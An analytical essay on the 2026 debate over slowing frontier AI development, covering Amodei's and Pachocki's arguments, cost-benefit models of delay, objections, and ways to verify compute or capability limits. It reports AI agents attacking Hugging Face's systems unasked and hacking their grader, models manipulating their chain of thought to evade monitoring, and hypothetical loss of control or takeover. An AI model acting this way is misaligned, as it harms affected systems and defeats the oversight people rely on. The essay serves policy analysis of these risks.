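By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted at least the option of slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had not yet agreed to slow down.

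### Why two AI leaders now want to go slower

In September both men went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing now. One is recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The acceleration is probably real, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is too uncertain to show how large it is.

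Amodei's other reason is an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of them might be able to take over the entire internet. The incident is good evidence of the faults, but not of how quickly the agents' abilities will grow.

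OpenAI paused its model training after the breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had long favoured faster progress, said companies might have to pace development to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or do much to deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. Amodei believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

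This is a good argument about alignment research, but researchers aren't the only people who need time. In 2023 a parliament could have started work on job losses or liability for an AI's mistakes, even though GPT-4 was a poor subject for studying deception. Amodei had already made a related point in June 2026, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Institutions that slow would benefit most from starting early.

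Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reaches a similar conclusion by a more technical route. OpenAI watches its models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. It avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training, so that models don't learn to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable, for several reasons:

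- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often does have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

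He also gives reasons not to slow AI research too much. People may need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Safety methods have also often grown out of advances in AI. For example, nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until models reasoned in writing. A complete halt might therefore delay safety research too, which is a reason to prefer pacing.

OpenAI is still trying to automate AI research, which Pachocki considers the only way to stay at the frontier. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that the company described its progress the same weekend Pachocki's essay appeared. If a company can't stay at the frontier without speeding up, voluntary slowdowns are unlikely to last. Both Pachocki and Amodei want governments to get involved.

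### What people could do with the time

The various arguments for slowing support different uses of the time, and some of those uses would need it sooner than others.

| Use of the time | Argument for it | When time would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Amodei: researchers can now learn a great deal from real models | Late, when models resemble the dangerous ones |
| Evaluation and monitoring | Pachocki: reading models' reasoning is becoming less reliable | Late, before each more capable model |
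| Law | Amodei: AI moves much faster than political institutions | Early, because laws take years |
| Public deliberation | The 2023 letter and 2025 statement: the public should have a say | Early, before companies have made the choice |
| Economic adjustment | The 2023 letter: people may not want to automate every job | Throughout, as jobs change |

The Hugging Face incident is mainly a reason to spend the extra time on alignment research and evaluation, since a better-informed public wouldn't have stopped the agents. Recursive self-improvement is a reason for all five uses of that time, because laws, debates and careers can't speed up along with the research.

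When AI replaces jobs, the speed of the change can greatly affect how many people are dismissed. Suppose AI halves the number of people an industry needs, and 2.5% of its original workforce retires each year. If the change takes 20 years, retirements can cover all the lost jobs. If it takes four years, retirements cover only a fifth of them, and the industry has to dismiss two-fifths of its original workers. But slower research helps workers only if it makes companies adopt AI more slowly.

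Grace argues more broadly that time is useful even if nobody knows in advance how it will help. A one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of that time well. Governments change, and public opinion can shift fast, as it did about Covid in February 2020. But events can also make things worse. For example, a government elected during the delay might care less about safety than the one before it.

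### The cost of a year's delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that life without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make people worry about AI, compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, where a patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

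Slowing AI research for too long could lose more lives than it saves. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that AI would prevent all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Then 60 million people would die during a one-year delay, but each percentage point the delay took off the chance of disaster would save 80 million lives on average. So the delay saves lives on balance only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.75 percentage points. The exact figure is a little lower, because some of the people who died during the delay would have died in the disaster anyway.

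If the risk starts at 10% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever remains, the first year of delay cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is enough to justify the delay. After three or four years, the yearly reduction is too small to justify waiting longer. If the risk starts at 5%, even the first year removes only half a percentage point, so it would be better not to wait.

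The threshold changes a great deal with what one counts:

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths, and everyone alive counts equally | 0.75 |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 |
| A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country considers only their own survival | About 0.07 |
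| An 85-year-old American considers only their own survival | About 9 |
| Extinction also prevents 12 billion births over the next century | 0.3 |

Old people have more reason to prefer an early launch, because they may not live to see the benefits of a later one. Bostrom argues that the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch too, since they have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore wait less. But if AI cured diseases without stopping ageing, the old would gain fewer years, and the case for hurrying would be weaker.

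A delay would also do less harm if people could have some of the benefits in the meantime. Grace suggests that narrower AI systems, built for medical research, could make much of the progress people hope for from superintelligence. If such systems prevented half of all deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million deaths instead of 60 million. This depends on whether a slowdown could exempt medical AI, and on whether medical AI could cure the hardest diseases.

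Counting future people usually favours more caution. If a trillion people might live in the future, 60 million deaths justify hurrying only if waiting would cut the risk by less than 0.006 percentage points. The threshold stays above zero because waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that AI might help prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of AI itself and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational.

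In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving future people out of the analysis. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and says that his paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but Häggström thinks policymakers may take it literally anyway. Häggström also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000, and wants most of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. These doubts are an argument for public deliberation even if the calculation favours speed, because the people who would bear the risk might reasonably refuse it.

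People can oppose rushing AI research without caring much about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's income per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk. A government could spend that money without slowing AI research, so the case for a slowdown also has to show that it would achieve something spending alone can't.

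### How long would Bostrom wait?

Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence could be worthwhile even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that success would give them 1,400, the life expectancy of someone whose annual risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have otherwise. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

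These figures compare launching now with never launching, so they say little about a delay of a year or two. For that, Bostrom has a model in which safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and k measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the model recommends launching at about 18.6%, after a wait of only eight months. If the risk halves every year, the wait is 2.6 years, because each year of waiting achieves so much more.

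The eight-month figure depends on a questionable simplification. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Among 8 billion people, that would be 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most people alive today are fairly young, so their death rate is low now and will rise later. With a death rate of 0.75%, the optimal wait under the same formula lasts until the risk has fallen to 6%, which takes about eleven years, or slightly less after accounting for aging. Bostrom's case against long delays is therefore weaker than his numbers imply, at least when safety work is making moderate progress.

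Later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a more realistic case, in which safety research might go fastest just after someone has built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely, because researchers could test the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing briefly, often for months or a few years. Like Amodei, he thinks extra time is more useful when researchers have the right models to study, but he would start the slowdown later. His plan requires people to recognise the right moment and still be able to stop, so lawmaking and public debate might need to begin well before then.

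### How much risk are riches worth?

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long people should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. They should continue as long as

δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, who spends about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If AI produces 10% growth with a 2% yearly risk, the cost is 12% against a gain of 10%, and people should stop at once. With a 1% risk the cost is only 6%, so they should continue for a while. As they get richer they have more to lose, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

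How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Economists measure this with a number, γ.

| Value of extra money | When to stop | Spending by then | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ = 1) | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

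If γ is 2 or more, money can improve a person's wellbeing only up to a limit. In a version of the model with a one-off risk, people with γ = 2 would accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite wealth. But they would accept 29% if AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does. So the case for taking large risks depends mostly on medicine, and economic growth alone is a weak reason to move quickly.

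Jones also finds that the acceptable risk rises to 91% if people discount the future much less, because every later generation would live longer too. Like Bostrom's 97%, this figure assumes that the alternative is never using AI. Future generations would lose hardly any of that benefit if AI arrived two years later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model allows for pauses, and a later correction to its code revealed some cases in which pausing was best.

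### What counting deaths leaves out

All these calculations would count a peaceful takeover in which nobody dies as a success. Bostrom defines the disaster as immediate universal death. Jones mentions that people might be "left behind", but his model includes only the chance that everyone dies. If AI systems took permanent control and gave everyone good health and a large income, that world would score very high in both models.

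One could include loss of control by deciding how bad it is compared with everyone dying. Let w be that fraction, r the number of percentage points by which a year's delay cuts the chance of extinction, and s the number by which it cuts the chance of a permanent but comfortable loss of control. The delay is then worth it if

r + w × s > 0.75

Barnett might set w close to zero for a lawful transfer of power. Someone who thinks the future is valuable mostly because people control it might set w close to 1. If w is 0.1 and a year's delay cuts the chance of losing control by three percentage points, the delay needs to cut the chance of extinction by only 0.45 points, instead of 0.75, to be worth it. And if a year of lawmaking and public debate cut the chance of losing control by eight points, the delay would be worth it even if it didn't reduce the chance of extinction.

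## What are the main objections to slowing?

People can think AI is very dangerous and still oppose slowing it down. *Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a 2023 debate in which all the participants thought AI might destroy the world. They couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible, or whether it would help. Besides the harm from delayed cures, they had to consider what rivals, companies and governments would do during a slowdown.

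### Rivals would not stop

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger.

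By September he thought recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack had provided that evidence, and he wrote that companies must slow down. His plan now included coordination among companies in democratic countries, which he had earlier dismissed as futile. His position changed less than this suggests, because in January he already thought democracies could go slightly slower if chip controls held their rivals back, and he still wants those controls.

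In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But in December he said he would back a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. These statements are consistent only if he mainly objects to a pause that China doesn't join.

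A country that slows down alone uses up its lead. Suppose America is eight months ahead of China and halves its speed, while China advances at America's old speed. China catches up after 16 months. America has by then made eight months' worth of progress, so it has gained eight extra months for safety work, exactly as long as its lead. More generally, the extra time is

L(1 − u)/(c − u)

where L is the lead in months, and u and c are the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of America's old speed. If China slows to 0.75, America gains 16 months instead of eight. If China slows to 0.5, it never catches up.

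If America slowed down, China might well slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The length of America's lead is also unclear. *America First*, an August 2026 essay, says only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether America could therefore slow down alone. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models released around Lunar New Year within a few percent of the leading American ones, though a gap in test scores is hard to convert into months.

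Asia Society also doubts that whoever leads in AI will win everything, since the most popular model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. If that doubt is justified, falling behind for a while would harm a country less than Amodei fears. That may change once AI does most AI research, because a short lead could then grow quickly.

An agreement would let the US and China both slow down without either losing its position. AI Impacts, a research group, asks what stops Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who all say AI is hugely risky, from agreeing to pause and then approaching China's leader. One difficulty is that China distrusts the offer. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony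 in AI". Chinese researchers complained that he wanted both cooperation and containment. They have a point, because the chip controls that give the US room to slow down also make China less willing to join an agreement.

One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a deal could be even harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Still, enemies did sign those treaties, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Rivalry with China is a strong reason for America not to slow down alone for longer than its lead lasts, but it doesn't show that a joint slowdown is impossible.

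### Chips and ideas would pile up

One objection is that slowing could create an overhang, a stock of unused chips or ideas that would allow a sudden jump in capability once the slowdown ended. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this problem in response to Grace's essay. Chips and training methods would keep improving while people held back, so a misaligned AI built later could take over more easily. Shah compared this to a saying that the IQ someone needs to destroy the world falls by a point every year and a half.

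Whether a slowdown creates an overhang depends on what it restricts. Suppose that each year companies normally quadruple the computing power they use to train their best models and make training three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computing power each year, or 144-fold over two years.

| What a two-year slowdown restricts | Gain during the slowdown | Jump when it ends |
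|---|---|---|
| All training of better models, but not chip production or research | None | 144-fold |
| Computing power used to train each model | 9-fold | 16-fold |
| Computing power used to train each model, and chip production | 9-fold | None |
| Training, chip production and research into better methods | None | None |

None of these slowdowns makes AI more capable than it would have been otherwise. In the worst case, AI capabilities jump all at once to the level they would have reached without the slowdown. People have had two more years to prepare, but no experience with the intermediate models, which might have shown them what to prepare for.

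The jump would probably be smaller than 144-fold in practice, because researchers would find fewer good ideas if they couldn't test them on new models, and companies would buy fewer chips if they had nothing better to sell. But some proposals would keep companies buying chips. AI Futures Project suggests making companies use most of their chips to serve customers, which would keep them earning money, and they could switch those chips back to training later. It also warns that companies might stockpile training data.

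Governments could release an overhang gradually by raising the limits in steps, but only if they were still in charge when the slowdown ended. If it ended because one country cheated, everyone might rush to use their chips at once. Overhang is therefore a good argument against halting training while chip production continues, but a much weaker one against pacing AI development.

### The careful would fall behind the careless

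Shah also worried that a slowdown would mainly penalise the companies that care about safety. If voters demanded limits on companies building artificial general intelligence, these might restrict companies with safety teams but miss those that dismissed the risk and said they were just making powerful tools.

One objection is that a voluntary slowdown is likely to hand the lead to a rival. Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. According to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), competition is so fierce that no leading company will risk slowing down alone. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for six, progress at the frontier is delayed by at most two months, and a rival leads for the other four.

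Amodei answers with what he calls a race to the top. When someone chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds those companies become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the tradeoff is worthwhile, because he considers Anthropic's own standards still "woefully inadequate". Almost any company can also persuade itself that it is the careful one.

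This is a strong objection to one company slowing down alone, but it hardly applies to rules that cover every company with enough chips, whatever it calls its products. Companies could also agree to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one version of this, in which an auditor tests several developers' models and every developer pauses if any model fails. However, antitrust law might forbid such an agreement unless the government allowed it.

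### Safety research needs the newest models

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would hurt alignment research, because researchers learn by trying their methods on real models and had made little progress in the years when they had to rely on theory. Belrose also thought alignment was going fairly well, and that a pause would create an overhang and drive research to countries that hadn't paused.

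Later events support the first of these arguments. A long pause in 2023 would have left researchers studying GPT-4, which couldn't have organised anything like the Hugging Face attack. But the attack makes it harder to believe that alignment is going well. One reader of Belrose's post objected that experts' concern wasn't the same as empirical evidence. That was reasonable in 2023, but the attack is empirical evidence.

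A pause today would also leave researchers with much better models to study than an earlier pause would have. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers could keep studying them without building the next generation. The objection would become stronger again if researchers learned all they could from today's models but dangerous models still worked differently.

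AI Futures Project thinks extra time will be most useful late in AI development, when haste is riskier and AI can help with alignment. It therefore sees a drawback in simply capping the share of their chips that companies can use for capabilities research, because most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. Belrose's argument is now mostly relevant to when to slow down and for how long.

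### Enforcement would concentrate power

One objection to slowing AI research is that whoever enforces the limits could abuse that power. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett expects calls for regulation to grow as AI improves, until even an indefinite pause becomes a mainstream idea. Enforcing such a pause might require something like a worldwide police state.

Enforcement would have to cover smaller groups of chips each year, because better methods reduce the number needed to train a given model. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year, it would take about 11,000 chips after two years, about 400 after five, and about two after ten. Inspectors can watch a few enormous data centres, but to find every pair of chips they would have to search homes and offices. Methods probably wouldn't improve that fast for ten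 years, especially if governments restricted research, but slower progress would cause the same problem later.

In the 2023 debate, one participant replied that governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. That is reassuring about liberty but suggests that an indefinite pause wouldn't last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that its proposed treaty creates some authoritarian risk but considers the present course worse. Nobody can reliably measure either risk. But a race could also concentrate power if one company or government got so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone else's consent.

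The risk of abuse also depends on the kind of rule. AI Futures Project notes that a government can't easily use a uniform limit on computing power to punish a company it dislikes. A rule based on experts' estimates of how dangerous each company is could work better under a responsible government, but a hostile one could abuse it more easily. The fear of concentrated power is a serious reason to avoid permanent bans and wide official discretion, but a much weaker objection to a short slowdown with simple, public limits.

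### Companies calling for limits would gain from them

Many critics of the 2026 proposals distrust the people making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei sincerely worries about AI but notes that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and didn't delay its stock-market listing. Geo News reports that Brian Roemmele, an entrepreneur, called Amodei's essay "the IPO story in essay form".

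Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have the support of a government that can impose enormous fines. Evaluators without that support might earn a fifth as much as the staff they work beside, and Karpf expects them to start applying for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

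David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, doesn't object to companies slowing down but wants them to ask for nothing in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline them instead of having the government approve their models. Liability helps, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company could pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $10 billion.

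Self-interest doesn't explain all the support for slowing. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed July's employee letter, believes that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. This doesn't really answer Karpf, who accepts that Amodei is sincere too. Better evidence is that Amodei holds two positions a selfish company would oppose. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks that states should generally be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that companies shouldn't escape lawsuits just by following the rules. These positions will be more convincing if he keeps them when Congress offers a deal.

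Companies profit from racing as well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI sold training data to AI developers. In a book excerpt that AI Frontiers published in October 2026, Garrison Lovely argues that people could stop the race but business interests stand in the way. The self-interest objection is a reason not to let AI companies write the rules or choose their own inspectors, but it doesn't show that slowing would be a mistake, because a policy can be good even if its supporters profit from it.

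### The threat is overstated

If AI isn't very dangerous, slowing it down delays its benefits for nothing. SE Gyges's *against doom and pause ai* collects statements by researchers who think alignment is manageable. One researcher believes that solving it for current systems is "fairly straightforward" and that ordinary research has a good chance of doing so within ten years.

An alignment solution that takes ten years could arrive years too late if Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. So an optimist about alignment can still have a reason to slow down. Gyges also quotes a warning that self-improving AI systems will need alignment methods that constantly adapt.

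Some sceptics would rather spend money on resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, for example, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can run without its computers is better prepared for power cuts and for cyberattacks, whether or not AI is involved. Resilience is therefore worth paying for even if fears about AI turn out to be wrong, unlike a slowdown.

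Resilience works only if people can still recover, which they couldn't after a permanent loss of control. It also takes time to build. If attackers get better tools every few months and a hospital needs two years to replace its old software, slower AI progress would give the hospital more protection for its money. The case for resilience is strong, but it counts against slowing only if the risk of irreversible harm is very small. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show how large that risk is, so people can still reasonably disagree about it.

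### What each objection counts against

The two sides often argue about different proposals. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an episode of the Astral Codex Ten podcast, Prophet (2026) reads a sketch in which a supporter proposes an enforceable agreement between America and China, and the opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally.

The objections about rival states and careless companies apply mainly to a country or company slowing down alone. They would lose most of their force if the two countries agreed to a verified two-year slowdown that covered every company, limited chip production and then eased in steps. Overhang, lost safety research, concentrated power and self-interested rules would still matter, but how much would depend largely on how well the agreement was designed. Only the objections that the threat is overstated and that slowing delays AI's benefits apply to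 every form of slowdown.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. Limits on chip production would shrink the overhang, but governments would have to inspect chip factories as well as data centres. A fixed end date would make it harder for officials to keep their new powers, but it would also end the slowdown even if alignment research was going badly.

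## How could a slowdown be carried out and checked?

A slowdown could limit the chips that companies use, the training runs they carry out, the research they hand to AI, or the models they release. In each case an inspector has to check that what a company declares is true, and that the company isn't hiding anything else. Finding hidden activity is usually harder. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but she can't learn from that whether the company has rented another data centre abroad.

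| What to limit | What an inspector can observe | What an inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales records, large buildings, electricity use | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| Training runs | How many chips ran, and for how long | Better methods that achieve more with the same chips |
| AI research done by AI | Chips assigned to research, logs of what AI agents did, the date a model starts work | Research disguised as safety work or customer service |
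| Release | What the public can use | Stronger models that the company keeps for itself |

Model releases are the easiest to check, but limiting them does little to slow research. A company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, and its unreleased models may be stronger than its public ones. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index of general capability, while its best public model scored 179.4, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

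An inspector can estimate how much computing a training run used with

C = N × F × u × t

where N is the number of chips, F is how many operations each can do per second, u is the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and t is the running time in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might reach 40% of that. So 10,000 H100s would do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The inspector never has to see the model itself, which helps when companies and countries want to keep secrets.

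### Why counting operations is no longer enough

The main AI safety laws in California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

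Anthropic has wanted a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on the higher threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

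David Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use. For most of this year's Claude models the gap is less than tenfold, but the worry about small companies is reasonable, and lawmakers could address it by exempting developers that spend little. A lower threshold would also go out of date. If training became three times as efficient every year, a tenfold cut would offset only about two years of progress.

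Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. A limit on all the chips a company uses for research could therefore work where a limit on single training runs fails.

Researchers disagree about how well even that would work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who favours faster development), lists 36 improvements used in two leading models. Researchers with only eight H100 chips could have developed about half of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses contrary evidence that most apparent progress in training efficiency came from a handful of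 methods whose benefits grow with scale. Such a method might double efficiency in a tiny experiment and multiply it by 1,000 in a huge one. Both findings could be right, because people may invent a method on a few chips but gain little from it until they can use many. In that case, limiting chips would slow AI progress without stopping people from inventing new methods.

OpenAI's Pachocki would rather limit what models can do, as measured by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Companies would agree on a minimum loss and not go below it until they could better understand and monitor their models. Inspectors could measure the loss early, before a model learned to act as an agent.

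Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.
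- **Companies could game it.** They could make small changes to training that worsened the loss without making the finished product any worse.
- **It could encourage riskier training.** A company that couldn't improve its base model would rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

Kaplan's evidence for the last point is preliminary. Among four recent Claude models that Anthropic tested, those with stronger base models misbehaved less, but the best-behaved model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. The first point is much better supported. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, while growth in its models' general capability scores hasn't sped up nearly as much. A fixed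 level of loss therefore doesn't reliably correspond to a level of danger.

Kaplan would combine loss with capability tests, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track how much model development work AI does. These measures are harder to game together than separately, but inspectors need access inside the company to check them because they can't infer any of them from electricity use.

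### Plan A: a deal between rivals

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. According to the project's announcement, the American and Chinese governments in the scenario agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the deal, America can slow down without China overtaking it, and China, which was losing the race, is guaranteed a tie. Since neither trusts the other, the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat.

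Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes roughly this order of steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies can design such chips and few factories can make them.
2. They locate the existing chips, using sales records and the fact that big data centres are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5%.
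3. They move those chips into licensed data centres, called whitesites, which the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train better models up to a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those AI systems to work on alignment until superintelligence looks safe.

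Alexander gives several reasons for not going slower. Arms-control deals often collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after a few years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so dangerous training may eventually be possible in a university laboratory. And one side could be using its hidden chips to build a military AI, though the project estimates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way.

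If the world has 20 million chips as good as an H100, a figure chosen for illustration, then the estimated 1.5% that could be hidden is 300,000 chips, which could do 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. A cheat could therefore quite easily train a model on the scale of this year's frontier models, but it would lack the computing power to run experiments as fast as everyone else. Kaplan's account of where progress comes from supports the project's reasoning, but only if the cheat can't get good ideas without running the experiments itself. Plan A makes research public so that outsiders can judge its safety, which could also help a secret project. The plan also slows the search for better algorithms, which is meant to offset that help.

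Each country could enforce the deal by destroying the other's AI chips, if it accepted losing its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that this leaves few options between complaining and wrecking both economies. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release, which American regulators consider too dangerous. The American president phones Xi Jinping, who agrees to a ban after both leaders bargain and make threats. The plan has no court or voting rule for such disputes. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but only experts might be able to recognize a dangerous training method, and they would probably disagree about it.

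The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, but thought that open research plus mutual deterrence would still be better than no deal. That may be true, but the reply doesn't explain why a government should put its economy within a rival's reach before knowing how disputes would end.
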